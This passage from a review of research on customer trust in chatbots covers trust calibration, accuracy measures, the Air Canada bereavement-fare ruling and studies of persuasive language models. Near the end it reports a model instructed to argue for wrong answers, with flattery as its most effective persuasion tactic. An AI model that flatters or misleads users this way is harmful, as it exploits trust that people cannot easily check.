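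Risk may matter mainly at an earlier stage, when a customer decides whether to use the chatbot at all. Across the 60 tasks in the preliminary study, people needed more trust for the tasks they rated as riskier (r = 0.68) and were less willing to use a chatbot for them (r = −0.77). The same level of trust could be enough for a customer to ask a chatbot about interest rates but not about a suspicious payment. This would fit the theory of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which people weigh their trust against the risk before they act. The 2019 study could not have detected this, because all its participants had already decided to use a chatbot.

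### Users: past experience, age and gender

No experiment here measured propensity to trust technology. The closest evidence is a second analysis of the 251 participants from 2022, which Law, van As and Følstad published in 2023 in *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*. They divided the participants into three groups by their past satisfaction with customer-service chatbots. Average overall trust was 3.28 in the least satisfied group, 4.32 in the middle group and 5.41 in the most satisfied. People who tended to choose chatbots when a company offered one also trusted this chatbot more, but how often they had used chatbots made no significant difference to their trust.

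Past satisfaction is narrower than a general tendency to trust technology, and its link with trust is hard to interpret because participants answered the questions about their past only after using the test chatbot. Law and colleagues acknowledge that this experience may have affected participants' memories, and the 2022 data contain a sign that it did. Random assignment should have made the groups roughly equal, but participants who had the humanlike chatbot and no breakdown reported an average past satisfaction of 5.07, while the other five groups averaged between 4.06 and 4.39. If this difference instead arose by chance in the assignment, part of the humanlike chatbot's small advantage may have come from having more contented users.

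Gender and age had no significant overall effect on trust, as in the 2019 study. Average trust was 4.21 among participants aged 18 to 30 and 4.41 among those over 40. Age had some effect on how ratings changed from one task to the next, but the pattern was complicated and also depended on the version of the chatbot.

The 2023 analysis only partly tests Nordheim and colleagues' expectation that such differences would appear among a wider public. Participants came from a paid online research panel, 90% had higher education, and only 10 were over 60. With 178 women and 69 men, the comparison by gender could also have missed a modest difference.

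### Responsiveness and brand

The 2019 evidence for responsiveness and brand came from what users wrote, and the 2022 experiment added more evidence of this kind. Law and colleagues asked participants what mattered most for trusting the chatbot's information and advice. They counted 56 mentions of a category that included speed and ease of use, and 47 of legitimacy, meaning whether people could check the answers against another source. One participant said they would have trusted the chatbot if it had been on their own bank's website, which is close to brand perception in the 2019 model.

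The repaired breakdown in 2022 is the closest these experiments come to testing responsiveness. Participants in that condition needed an extra message to get the same answer, and their overall trust was about 0.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A proper test would keep the answers identical and vary only how long the chatbot takes to give them. It would also need to include several delays, since some of the 2019 users thought a short pause might make a chatbot seem more human.

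The use of fictitious companies limits what the experiments can show about brand. It let the researchers control everything participants knew about the bank or airline, but it also meant that nobody had a prior opinion of the company. An experiment on brand perception would have to present the same chatbot, with the same answers and mistakes, under the names of two companies, one that participants already trust and one that they do not.

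## Can the model tell whether users' trust is deserved?

The model concerns what makes people trust a chatbot. Whether that trust is deserved depends on how reliable the chatbot is, which Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli did not measure. Similarly, an experiment that presented one chatbot under two companies' names could show that a respected name raises trust, but not that the extra trust was deserved, since the chatbot's answers would be the same.

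### Trust calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Researchers who study autopilots, factory controls and other automation have terms for this problem. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines calibration as how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust can also fall short of a system's capabilities, as it did among paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See call this distrust, but the later term undertrust distinguishes it from active suspicion.

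Trust can be too coarse as well as too high or too low. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. They use "functional specificity" to mean how much trust varies between the parts of a system. A customer with functionally specific trust might rely on a bank's chatbot for opening hours but not for tax rules.

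Følstad and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely. When they write that trust in technology is "continuously calibrated", they mean that it changes with experience, as it did in their own experiments after a breakdown. But trust can change with experience and still match reliability poorly. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, cite a study in which people judged a system that had fallen from perfect to 80% reliability more harshly than one that had been at 80% throughout. The systems were by then equally reliable, so the two judgements could not both be accurate.

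Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies that tried to match trust to a system's abilities. They accepted a study only if the researchers had assessed trust, at least defined the system's ability, and compared the two. The 2019 study meets only the first requirement.

Most of the 96 studies compare people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people may trust the more reliable system more and still overtrust both. Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes, but the correlation can be strong even when people overreact to the changes. In 18 of the papers, researchers calculated how much people should have relied on the system and measured how far they departed from that. Jensen's team, for example, asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they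 could check themselves or delegate to an automated aid. The team could then use the aid's reliability to calculate how many images a participant should have delegated. This measure is also ambiguous, because some people delegate just to save effort.

None of the 96 was a field study, but researchers could run one by recruiting users at the end of real conversations, as Nordheim and colleagues did.

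### Two users with the same trust score

Suppose two customers ask a bank's chatbot whether there is a fee for withdrawing cash abroad. One is correctly told that there is. The other gets a short, polite and well-worded reply that withdrawals are free. Both are satisfied and rate the chatbot's expertise and their own trust in it at 6 out of 7. Their other ratings are average.

The 2019 regression predicts a trust score of about 5.7 for both customers. This is the average trust score of 5.57, plus 0.21 for each point by which their expertise rating exceeds the average of 5.32. The equation does not include the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. The misinformed customer will probably discover the mistake on a bank statement, weeks after filling in the questionnaire.

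One statement in the expertise scale comes close to measuring accuracy. Nordheim and colleagues wrote it themselves, and in their translation it reads "I experienced to get my question answered". It had the highest loading of the five expertise statements on the expertise component (0.94). But the customer who got the wrong answer would agree with it as readily as the customer who got the right one.

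Someone who knows the bank's fees would have to mark each answer right or wrong to tell the two customers apart. Even then, a single wrong answer does not prove overtrust. If the chatbot is right 98 times out of 100, the customer who got a wrong answer may be justified in trusting it generally, though not in believing that answer. Researchers would also need to know how often the chatbot is right about that kind of question, and have a measure of trust they could compare with that figure. A rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular rate of correct answers. Customers could instead estimate, as a percentage, how likely the answer is to be right.

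Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use two measures that suit data of this kind. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bands according to people's confidence in them. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

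ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

For example, a chatbot might answer 100 customers. Sixty are 90% confident in the answers they get, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. The other 40 are 70% confident, and 28 of their answers (70%) are right. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

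The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 100 imaginary customers would score 0.53 if ties count as half, so although they are only moderately overconfident on average, they can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

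Such data would also reveal undertrust. The questionnaire doesn't show whether the 2019 participant who disliked robots and wanted human contact was turning down good help or sensibly avoiding bad help.

### Which of the model's factors follow accuracy?

| Factor | Does it follow the accuracy of the answers? |
|---|---|
| Perceived expertise | Partly, when users can recognise a wrong answer |
| Responsiveness | Hardly: a wrong answer can arrive just as fast |
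| Perceived risk | Only if the risk users have in mind is that of a wrong answer |
| Brand perception | Weakly: some companies may check their answers more carefully |
| Propensity to trust technology | No: it is a trait of the user |

Perceived expertise comes closest to showing whether users' trust is deserved, but the free-text replies behind it mix correctness with presentation. One user wrote that the chatbot's "style of presentation seems professional and knowledgeable", which could equally describe a well-written wrong answer.

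The few users in the 2019 study who mentioned risk were often thinking of privacy. They felt safe because they had not needed to give the chatbot personal or sensitive information. A chatbot that doesn't need such information can still give wrong answers about fees.

Wischnewski and colleagues classify a system's reputation and human-likeness as sources of unwarranted trust, because neither affects how reliable the system is. This seems slightly too strict for a company's brand, since a careful company may well deserve its customers' trust. But the brand is the same on every answer, so it cannot help a customer tell a right answer from a wrong one.

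Lee and See suggest that people with a high propensity to trust may be better at adjusting their trust, and think the idea deserves more research. They cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured how complacent people were about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent 18.7%.

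The model has no factor for a chatbot's openness about its limits, though this openness may do more to calibrate trust than any factor the model includes. One user in the 2019 study wrote of the chatbot, "It is honest about saying what it can and cannot do". Nordheim and colleagues counted such comments under the interpretation of requests. A clear statement of what a chatbot cannot do should lower trust where the chatbot is weak. Khastgir's team found that people who learned about an autonomous vehicle's capabilities and limitations trusted it more, and that those with the less capable vehicle had fewer accidents.

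However, information about a system does not always help. Wischnewski and colleagues describe the results of such interventions as mixed, and some interventions added to people's workload. Timing seems to matter. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people did better with cues shown only when they relied on the system too much or too little than with constant information about its performance.

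### The case for the model

Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli wanted to explain users' trust because they considered it critical to the uptake of chatbots. They did not set out to measure how well that trust matched a chatbot's accuracy. A user's impression of the chatbot matters more than its accuracy for explaining uptake, because a customer who thinks an accurate chatbot is incompetent will phone the company instead.

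There is also some evidence that customers judge accurately what these chatbots can do. Of the 24 users whom Følstad and Skjuve interviewed, 19 thought the chatbot could handle simple requests and did not expect it to match a human employee. Some of those who asked harder questions knew they were testing the limits of what it could do, but tried anyway because it took little effort. Følstad and Skjuve suggest that users had realistic expectations because both chatbots introduced themselves as able to help only with simple requests, and because users could see immediately whether an answer was adequate. In Lee and See's terms, these users' trust was functionally specific.

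Wider research partly supports this view. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that people generally distinguish more reliable systems from less reliable ones without special help. But some studies found that people overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted reliable ones.

Users may know which tasks a chatbot can handle and still not notice when it gets one wrong. Følstad and Skjuve relied on users' own accounts of whether they had succeeded. Fourteen users said the chatbot's answer or a link had solved their problem, and eight said they had been unsuccessful. In six of the eight cases the chatbot lacked the features to handle the request, and in two the user did not understand its answer. None of the eight involved a wrong answer that the user believed, but interviews are a poor way to find such answers. Følstad and Skjuve interviewed 71% of the users on the day of the chatbot conversation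 or the day after, before some mistakes would have been discovered.

How well users can judge an answer depends on what they ask. A user who wants the login page finds out within seconds whether the link works, but one who asks about a refund rule does not know the rule and may have nothing to compare the answer with.

### A wrong answer about a refund

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is about a rule of this kind. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests after travel.

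Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week of the conversation, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong, so Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

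If Moffatt had filled in the 2019 questionnaire straight after the conversation, the ratings might well have been high. The answer was specific and polite, it appeared on a well-known airline's own website, and nothing about it seemed risky. The model would have explained Moffatt's trust quite well, but it would not have shown that the answer was wrong.

The case does not show overtrust in Lee and See's sense, because Rivers had to decide whether one customer had acted reasonably, not how often the chatbot was right. A customer's trust can be reasonable given what the customer knows and still be higher than the chatbot's record justifies.

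Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A language model may have generated the false information, but someone at the airline may equally have made a mistake when writing a prepared answer. Intent-based chatbots can therefore mislead people too, even if many of their failures are easy to see.

### Fluent mistakes

Language models make the problem harder because their mistakes can be as fluent as their correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell the two apart. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from many fields, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

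In the part of the study where participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they did little better than chance.

| Model | AUC of participants' confidence | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

A model's confidence is the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally do not see. These probabilities contained considerably more information about which answers were likely to be wrong than the models' explanations did.

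Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. People were also less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which this opening matched the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because doubting the model's answer did not tell them which answer was right.

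These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong. A company's chatbot should make fewer mistakes about the company's products. But a lower error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to recognise, and it gives customers less reason to look for them.

Customers could check a chatbot's answers for errors, but many people apparently don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of product research in which people using a language-model search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. In another study it cites, several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

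In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience corrects this. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for each time, so that in the early conversations it was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others.

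When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. People tended to rely on the model from the start and became more cautious only when they had evidence of its mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, which is a reason for caution about friendly chatbots.

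This result fits Følstad and Skjuve's suggestion that customers judge chatbots realistically because they can see at once whether an answer works. It also suggests that their judgement will fail when mistakes are slow to show or never do. A customer notices a broken link immediately and an unexpected fee some weeks later, but if a chatbot wrongly says that they cannot have a refund, they may never find out. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to customer service, where chatbots do not normally argue with customers about logic puzzles, but the dependence on feedback probably does.
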